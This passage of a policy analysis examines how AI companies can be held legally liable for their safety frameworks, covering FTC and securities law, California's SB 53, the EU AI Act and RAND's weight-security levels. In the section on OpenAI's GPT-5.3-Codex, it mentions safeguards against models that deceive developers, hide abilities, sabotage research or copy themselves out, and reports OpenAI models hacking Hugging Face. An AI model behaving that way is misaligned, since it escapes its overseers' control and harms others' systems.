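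The complaint about Uber's monitoring is the closest to the hypothetical case. Uber said it had an internal control, let it lapse and kept benefiting from the claim. Hackers had also taken data from Uber, but the FTC did not need the theft to show that the monitoring claim was false. However, all five companies settled, so most of these allegations never went to trial.

These companies had made claims about their customers' own data or communications, while a security tier for weights mainly protects the public from whoever might steal a model. An AI company could therefore argue, as these companies could not, that nobody chooses a chatbot for how its weights are guarded. The FTC presumes that express claims are material to customers' choices, but a company can rebut that presumption. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had used its safety record to win business customers.

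The company might also argue that its framework contributes to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after the activist Marc Kasky sued it under California law for allegedly false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that the statements could count as commercial speech, even though they concerned the treatment of workers rather than the quality of the shoes. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. The California court's reasoning would apply fairly well to an AI company that describes its safety measures to its customers.

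The remedy for a first offence is usually modest. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency generally cannot impose these for a first deceptive statement unless the company has also broken a more specific rule. Instead, it gets an order, and penalties follow if the company breaks it. Twitter accepted an order over its security claims in 2011 and paid $150 million in 2022 for using contact details collected for security to target advertisements. An order over the missing control could therefore make a voluntary measure mandatory, with outside assessments for 20 years. The FTC would have to draft the order precisely. In 2018 an appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying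 what the company had to do or stop doing. A framework with a specific list of controls would make the order easier to draft.

The FTC is now investigating the AI companies under the same law. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others for possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, The Pulse of NH reports. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relying on an Axios source, reports that the FTC's requests included marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic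 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Investigators who have both a company's marketing and its records of safeguards could find the missing control by comparing the two. But there is no public evidence that the FTC is examining security tiers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that at the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, and it seems to have announced none since. Politics may also affect whether it acts. Its chairman sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

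State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, often with penalties for a first offence. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the complaints mostly concern children and vulnerable users but also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of how OpenAI manages risk. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), one demand is that OpenAI stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would go further than OpenAI's own framework. But the press accounts do not describe a claim that OpenAI broke that framework, and the states have yet to prove their allegations.

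Private consumers can also sue under some state laws. In California, they must have lost money or property because of the deception. Under *Kwikset* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled as made in the USA, buyers meet this requirement if they would not have bought the product had the label been accurate. A subscriber who paid for one chatbot over another because of the claim about Tier 3 might meet this test, if a judge believed that was the reason.

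### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), or S-1, which includes its share prospectus, on 26 October. The shares were listed in November at an offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A false statement about safety can now lose a great many people money, and some of them can sue even if they never read the statement.

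In a typical securities fraud suit under Rule 10b-5, investors must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume reliance, on the theory that the price reflects the company's public statements. This presumption lets thousands of shareholders sue together for damages. Investors in a private company can also sue under the rule, but they generally have to show that they themselves relied on the statement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue too, without proving reliance or loss.

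A false statement outside a financial document can also support a fraud claim. SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach its customers, claimed in a "Security Statement" on its website that it had good password practices and access controls, while its staff complained internally about serious weaknesses. The SEC sued in 2023. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims about press releases and blog posts that praised the company's security in vaguer terms. He let the fraud claim about the Security Statement proceed because investors could read the website too. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial. A Risk Report that names a tier is more like the Security Statement than the blog posts, because it makes a specific claim.

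Investors can also lose money without a theft. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but it found no evidence of misuse. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The share price fell when The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw. In 2021 an appeals court held that describing a risk as only possible could mislead investors if it had already happened, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

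Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that hackers could gain access to information about its models, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It said the hackers could be states or company insiders, including someone who gets a job there under a false identity. It also warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings would help Anthropic against an investor who claimed to have thought the weights were safe from everyone. They would help much less if the company knew it lacked a control it had publicly claimed to have. The SEC's staff can ask a company to substantiate its claims before a listing, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, but the SEC does not vouch for those claims, and Anthropic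 had to say so on the cover.

Buyers can sue over a false statement in the S-1 under Section 11 of the Securities Act, without proving that Anthropic knew it was false. But Section 11 damages are measured from no higher than the offer price of $83, so investors cannot recover anything while the shares are worth more than that. They must also trace their shares to the offering. This may be difficult because Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, and buyers on the exchange usually cannot tell whose shares they got.

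Statements about the future are harder to challenge. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A plaintiff would have to show that he did not mean this or that he later went ahead without such confidence, though going ahead might show only that he had changed his mind. Anthropic could also point to the S-1, where, on thezvi's reading, it told investors it would not slow down alone. Federal law gives listed companies extra protection for forecasts and plans that come with meaningful warnings, but not for those made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic's plans will therefore be somewhat safer from lawsuits in its later reports than in the S-1.

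In the invented case, investors would have a plausible suit if the gap became public in June and the shares fell. They would still have to show what the people behind the March report knew. If only the engineer knew that the rule was off, the company could say it had made an honest mistake. Its position would be much worse if it discovered the gap in May and then repeated the claim.

### Directors' duties

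Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In its S-1, it says it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue if the directors get this balance wrong. In a private company, those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two per cent of Anthropic would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price, so the listing made it possible for many more people to meet the threshold.

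Shareholders who sued the directors would rarely win. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. If the board recorded its reasons, it could defend dropping a safeguard or keeping an expensive one. Shareholders who disagree cannot easily replace the board either, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through its share, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

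Shareholders of any Delaware company can also sue directors for failing to oversee it. They must prove bad faith, meaning the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or knowingly ignored its warnings. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no board-level system for monitoring food safety when its products caused a deadly listeria outbreak, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against its directors to go ahead. SolarWinds shareholders failed with a similar claim in 2022. The judge noted that they had not shown the directors let the company break the law, rather than take a business risk.

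A voluntary framework is not by itself law in this sense, so the directors in the invented case would probably escape liability. They would be more likely to be held liable if they had read a report in February that the rule was off and done nothing, or if a statute required the company to follow its framework. Any damages would go to the company, not to the shareholders who sued.

Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect board minutes and similar records. The inspection could be more useful than the suit, because the records might show whether anyone had told the directors about the missing control. But the shareholders must first show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. With no theft to raise suspicion, they would probably need someone inside the company to tell them the control was missing.

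## Which laws require companies to follow their own frameworks?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, under which the duty to follow a framework begins in 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act instead requires an adequate level of security, and a company's framework mainly helps to show how the company provides it.

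### How a company's own words become law

SB 53 prescribes ten topics that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the company. The topics, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, include capability thresholds, the protections tied to them, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models that a company uses internally. On security, a developer must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally means that the company has not published the weights for download, so the weights of a chatbot that anyone can use online would still count as unreleased.

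The act requires a company to follow the framework it publishes or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company chooses the protections in that framework, as the act does not set a security tier or specify any attacker that a developer must be able to stop.

California's legislators found that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, though some reported less than others. The legislators built on the companies' own documents, so they did not have to decide which protections would suit models that did not yet exist, and companies can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

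In the invented case of the missing control, where the two-person approval rule was off from January to May, California's Attorney General would need to show only that the framework required the rule and that the company had not followed it. It wouldn't matter that nobody had stolen anything, relied on the framework or lost money.

The company's statement on 1 March that its weights "are protected to Tier 3" could be a second violation, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. The act provides a defence for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but not for breaking the framework. If managers had good grounds to believe that the rule was on, the company might avoid a penalty for the statement but not for the lapse, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

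The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules. The Code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations |
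| What it must contain about weight security | Practices against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | A goal naming the attackers to withstand, and measures to meet it |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories undertake to; the act requires adequate security in any case |
| How the company may amend it | At will; it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The same | The same | At will, with a log of changes; it sends the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
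| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework; some other duties a year earlier | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

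New York nearly adopted a stricter law. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated amendments before signing the bill, and signed the amendments separately on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats most of California's wording, but goes further by requiring a detailed framework and creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to carry out the law. That office might one day require developers to describe their weight security more precisely.

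The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit of whether a company complies. The audits and the duty to follow a framework start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of the act's other obligations start in 2027.

### Europe's duty to be secure

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty applies however little a company promises in its own framework. A company may sign the Code to show how it complies, or persuade the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

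Under the safety chapter, a signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should withstand. Those attackers must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The signatory then adopts the security measures listed in an appendix, or substitutes that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

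A Security Goal is much like a security tier, but the company has less freedom in choosing it. Under SB 53, an American company could leave all insiders out of the attackers a tier is meant to withstand, as long as it described its practices against them. A signatory of the Code has to include insiders among those attackers.

European law would also treat the missing control differently. A California court would ask whether the company had followed its two-person rule, while the Commission could ask whether the weights were adequately protected without it. If limits on outgoing data and close monitoring had protected the weights just as well, the company might satisfy the Commission but not the California court. A company that followed every step of a weak framework could face the opposite result.

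The Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaches of these duties on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, it had promised to treat signatories still implementing the Code as acting in good faith. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not seem to have announced any fines, or any formal findings that a company broke its framework, in the first months of enforcement. It can begin by requesting documents or access to a model without telling the public, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence of how closely it is looking.

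### Safer to promise less

SB 53 has the side effect of giving companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. Suppose two companies both require two employees to approve every transfer of model weights. The first states this rule in its framework, while the second writes only that it uses access controls appropriate to the risk. If both suspend the rule for four months, the first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can argue that its remaining controls were appropriate. The second company is in a safer legal position even though it told the public less.

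SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a fairly general description would probably comply. But a document with nothing of substance about weight security would be risky, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework. A company that wants to sell to banks or hospitals may also have commercial reasons to be specific.

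Companies can also change their frameworks without an official having to approve the change or find the stated reasons convincing. SB 53 does not make clear whether a company may already rely on a material change during the 30 days it has to publish it. If it may, it could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic's procedure for the RSP is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Rewriting a framework should not excuse an earlier violation, though. In the invented case, the company could abolish the two-person rule in June and still owe a penalty for breaking it from January to May.

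The good-faith exception for false statements covers only statements that were also reasonable. A company that announced it had reached Tier 3 without checking its controls would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable. The exception is more useful to a company whose engineers checked the controls and made a defensible judgement about whether they were strong enough.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the leading companies earn far more than that. Under the EU's rules, a company with annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The total under SB 53 would depend heavily on what a court counted as one violation, which the act does not define. A court might treat four months without two-person approval as a single violation, or it might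 count each unapproved transfer separately.

Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits. The laws might indirectly help shareholders who sue directors, because a company that departs from its framework now breaks the law.

### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its RSP. The company said this would be its framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy.

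The two documents define catastrophe differently. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, if a model contributes to them in certain ways. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" for far worse outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence, and deals with statutory definitions in "separate compliance frameworks" to keep the RSP focused on the risks it considers most important. Anthropic also has a legal reason to separate the documents, although the footnote does not mention it. If the RSP were its SB 53 framework, each commitment in it could become grounds for a penalty.

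In the RSP, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for model weights, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may replace particular controls as long as the new measures are at least as robust. Anthropic doesn't list the controls there and says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. Its compliance framework also covers weight security, but SB 53 requires Anthropic only to describe its practices, not to maintain any particular level of protection. The statute requires more than the RSP in one respect, because the description must address insiders as well as outsiders, and unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft.

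Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework does not bind Anthropic's internal use of its models, and SB 53 may allow this. The act requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its protections before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages the resulting risks. A framework that omitted these descriptions would break the law, but one that described them while committing the company to very little might comply. The complaint matters because the compliance framework is the document the Attorney General can most easily enforce, while outsiders usually judge Anthropic by the RSP.

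Amodei defends both the compliance framework and the third version of the RSP as necessary for flexibility, thezvi reports. Flexibility is a reasonable argument for keeping ambitious research goals out of a document that carries penalties, because a company that could be sued for missing a goal would set easier ones. It is a weaker argument for leaving out controls Anthropic already has. If Anthropic replaced one of these controls, it could amend the framework and would only have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could give its ASL-3 protections more legal force, with little added burden, by naming the main ones in the framework.

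SB 53 still applies to the RSP in part, because it prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If Anthropic falsely claimed in a Risk Report that a control was protecting its weights, it might violate this rule even if its compliance framework never mentioned the control. A prosecutor could also argue that the RSP meets the act's definition of a framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic would presumably reply that it published a different document to comply with the act, and point to the footnote. No court seems to have considered this question.

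### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI used a model at that level on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

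The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* classes the release as "evading the rules". It points to the introduction of OpenAI's safety report for the model, where the company said it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High capability.

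The group read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In the same safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards were required regardless of autonomy. It promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions.

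OpenAI's reading makes some sense for safety, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research unnoticed. But the law requires a company to comply with the framework it published, and OpenAI concedes that a reader could interpret that text differently. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Calvin read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity.

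If the group's reading is right, OpenAI probably did not have the required safeguards. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this kind of monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report for internal use.

OpenAI could also lose on its own reading if the model did have long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that proxy tests had not shown such autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for it. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

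- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model passed 80 per cent of the scenarios, against about 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI itself said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a set of longer attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors. The model solved none of them.

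OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen sufficient evidence of it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a strong argument for caution, but in court the Attorney General would normally have to prove the violation, and doubts about OpenAI's tests might not be enough.

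A judge would also have to decide how to interpret a company's framework when a penalty depends on it. Courts often resolve ambiguities in a contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to interpret narrowly any law that imposes a penalty, which would help it. Neither rule clearly applies to a framework that the company wrote and the state enforces.

The good-faith exception might cover OpenAI's claim about activating safeguards, especially as the company explained its reading in the same report, but it would not cover a failure to follow the framework. If the note in the system card changed the requirement rather than clarifying it, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could not have used the change to excuse its earlier conduct. The Midas Project argued that, in any case, OpenAI should have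 clarified the rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not seem to have announced a case by early December 2026, and we can't infer from its silence which reading it prefers. On the public evidence, The Midas Project has a good but not overwhelming argument that OpenAI broke the wording of its framework.

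Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. After the hack, it would be harder to argue that the models lacked the relevant autonomy.

### What Congress might replace

A federal law could strengthen these duties or remove them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. thezvi describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and says the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He concludes that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

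Calvin acknowledged that the draft contained good provisions, but he objected that it appeared to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI deployments and set what he called an enormously high bar for the federal government to stop a company from developing or deploying its systems. Thezvi reports that Amodei accepted Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Amodei also defended the company's record on state regulation, saying it had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one California adopted.

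A single national law would spare companies from having to satisfy several states with slightly different rules, and a federal agency could have more technical expertise than an attorney general's office. But if a federal law displaced SB 53 without imposing a similar duty, a company's framework would become voluntary again until a state or federal replacement took effect. For this question, whether a bill preserves the duty to follow a published framework matters more than how many state provisions it displaces.

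Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that legally enforceable standards should cover the whole industry. His November essay set out five principles for federal legislation, which Business Today lists as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, and rules on the pace of development.

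California could penalise Anthropic for cutting short its own 14-day wait only if the wait were in its SB 53 framework, or if the company misled the public about observing it. Anthropic could remove the wait from that framework at any time. Under the kind of law Amodei proposes, Congress or a regulator would set the waiting period for every company, so no company could shorten it by editing its own policy.

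## What does a security tier require, and what would break it?

A legal duty to follow a framework is only useful if people can tell when a company has broken it. For the security of model weights, that depends on how the company defined its tier. Some companies define a tier by the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, some by a list of protections, and some by both. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes five classes of attacker and a security level to match each.

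### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker if the target had only basic security. They then assigned the measures against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. The levels therefore rest on expert estimates rather than test attacks on real AI companies.

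| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers and encrypted in transit, outside security reviews |
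| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
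| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The budgets leave out what attackers have already built, which for a state may include decades of work on access and infrastructure.

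RAND defines the levels as likelihoods, so no level guarantees that nobody will ever steal the weights. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most priority operations by the top states.

The lists of controls are tentative too. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to adapt them. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and whether limits on outgoing data do much good. If a company announced that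 it had reached SL4, even well-informed outsiders might disagree about what that requires.

### Attempts to make the top levels testable

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn the highest level into specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. Their first draft, from March 2026, adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so organisations already using the catalogue can see what more SL5 would require.

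In the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The systems that handle weights directly sit inside that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single facility and running only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. Data sent between facilities over the wider network must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

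An inspector could check many of these requirements directly, such as whether the two devices come from different suppliers. But a company that met the whole draft would still not have reached SL5, because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues say many other controls are necessary. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. The company itself decides which models need SL5, and its chief security officer or a site manager certifies the facilities. An official would certify a classified government site.

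RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a Security Level 5 (SL5) design for running trained models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction and communication rules that engineers have checked mathematically. A mathematical check can show that a component follows its specification, which is stronger evidence than a failed break-in attempt, but it cannot show that the specification covers every route to the model's weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

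*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST write voluntary standards that include SL4 and SL5 protections for model integrity, which guard against tampering such as hidden backdoors. RAND has also extended its five levels to research insights, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A company could therefore reach SL4 for one asset or danger but not another, so a claim to have reached SL4 is incomplete unless it specifies which asset and danger it covers.

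Even with a finished standard, someone would have to check that companies comply. RAND researchers studying how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules treated security requirements and the verification of compliance as two separate parts of a working system.

### How the companies' tiers compare

Anthropic defined its ASL-3 Security Standard mainly by attackers. In version 2.2 of its policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic put these attackers in scope:

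- hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate espionage teams
- employees, except those who have or can request access to systems that process weights (an exception whose reach people dispute)
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm, and it planned further tests to confirm that.

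Anthropic also had to show that it met the standard by modelling the threats, aligning its protections with recognised security frameworks, planning audits, and documenting how models running on a partner's systems would meet the same criteria. These tasks left it a lot of discretion. For example, it wrote only that it expected to control access with "a combination of" physical security, encryption, access management and similar measures.

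A company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Both cover criminal syndicates, terrorists and corporate spies, but RAND makes protection against insiders a key goal of SL3, with no exception for employees who work with the weights.

In the September 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends security broadly in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. Using RAND's levels makes conversion easier, but "in line with" could mean stopping the same attackers, having every control on RAND's list, or having most of them.

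OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires security controls for models with "High" capability, under headings such as threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development, monitoring and independent audits. It does not tie these controls to a RAND level or to a particular class of attacker. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for "Critical" capability, and promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had written one.

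| Danger from the model | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make biological or similar weapons | ASL-3 | About SL2 | Controls for High capability |
| AI research, lower threshold | ASL-3 | About SL3 | Controls for High capability |
| AI research, higher threshold | At least ASL-4, against state-level thieves | About SL4 | Controls for Critical capability, not yet written |

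The thresholds in each row are similar but not identical. Anthropic and Google match most closely in the bottom row, where both had state-level thieves in mind. Anthropic now describes the security it recommends against well-resourced attackers as roughly in line with SL4. There is no justified way to convert OpenAI's High standard to an SL number. Its controls might stop a criminal syndicate, but that depends on how well OpenAI implements them, which can't be judged from the headings.

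For biological weapons, Google recommended a lower security level than Anthropic promised. This is a fair criticism of Google's framework, but it is weak evidence about which company's model weights are safer, because Google has defended itself against state hackers for many years and may well exceed its own recommendation.

### Stopping attackers or ticking off controls

A tier defined by its outcome, such as "withstands criminal syndicates", describes what the public cares about but is very hard to verify. A company can hire people to attack its systems, though a realistic test of SL3 would take about ten experienced professionals several months and cost up to $1 million. A test of SL4 could cost up to $10 million, and no company can hire the thousand state hackers needed for a realistic test of SL5.

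A single test wouldn't prove much. Suppose one company's security system would stop nine in ten attacks by a criminal syndicate, and another's only half. The weaker system would still pass one test half the time. If each company ran five independent tests, the stronger system would have a 59 per cent chance of passing them all and the weaker one about 3 per cent. Five tests would provide useful evidence, but they could cost each company $5 million, and the results would soon be out of date because the systems and the attackers' methods keep changing.

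A list of controls is much easier to check. For example, an auditor can look at the settings and logs to see whether two people must approve access to the weights. But a company can satisfy a list without being secure. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive protections that keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. A thief would take that copy. Spending more on software security would not close this gap or stop an employee who had taken a bribe.

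A company can meet a measurable requirement, such as a staffing level, without showing that its model weights are safe. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports a figure of 5.2 per cent and says this fulfilled the commitment. A year earlier, the company had put the share at around 8 per cent. The drop doesn't show that security had got worse, since a fast-growing company can hire security staff while their share of its workforce falls.

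The two approaches work best together. A framework could name the attackers it aims to stop and list a few controls that the company will always have in place. Outsiders could then call a missing control a breach without settling whether a criminal syndicate would have got in. The company also could not claim compliance by pointing to the list if testers repeatedly stole the weights while every control was in place.

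### From lists to outcomes to arguments

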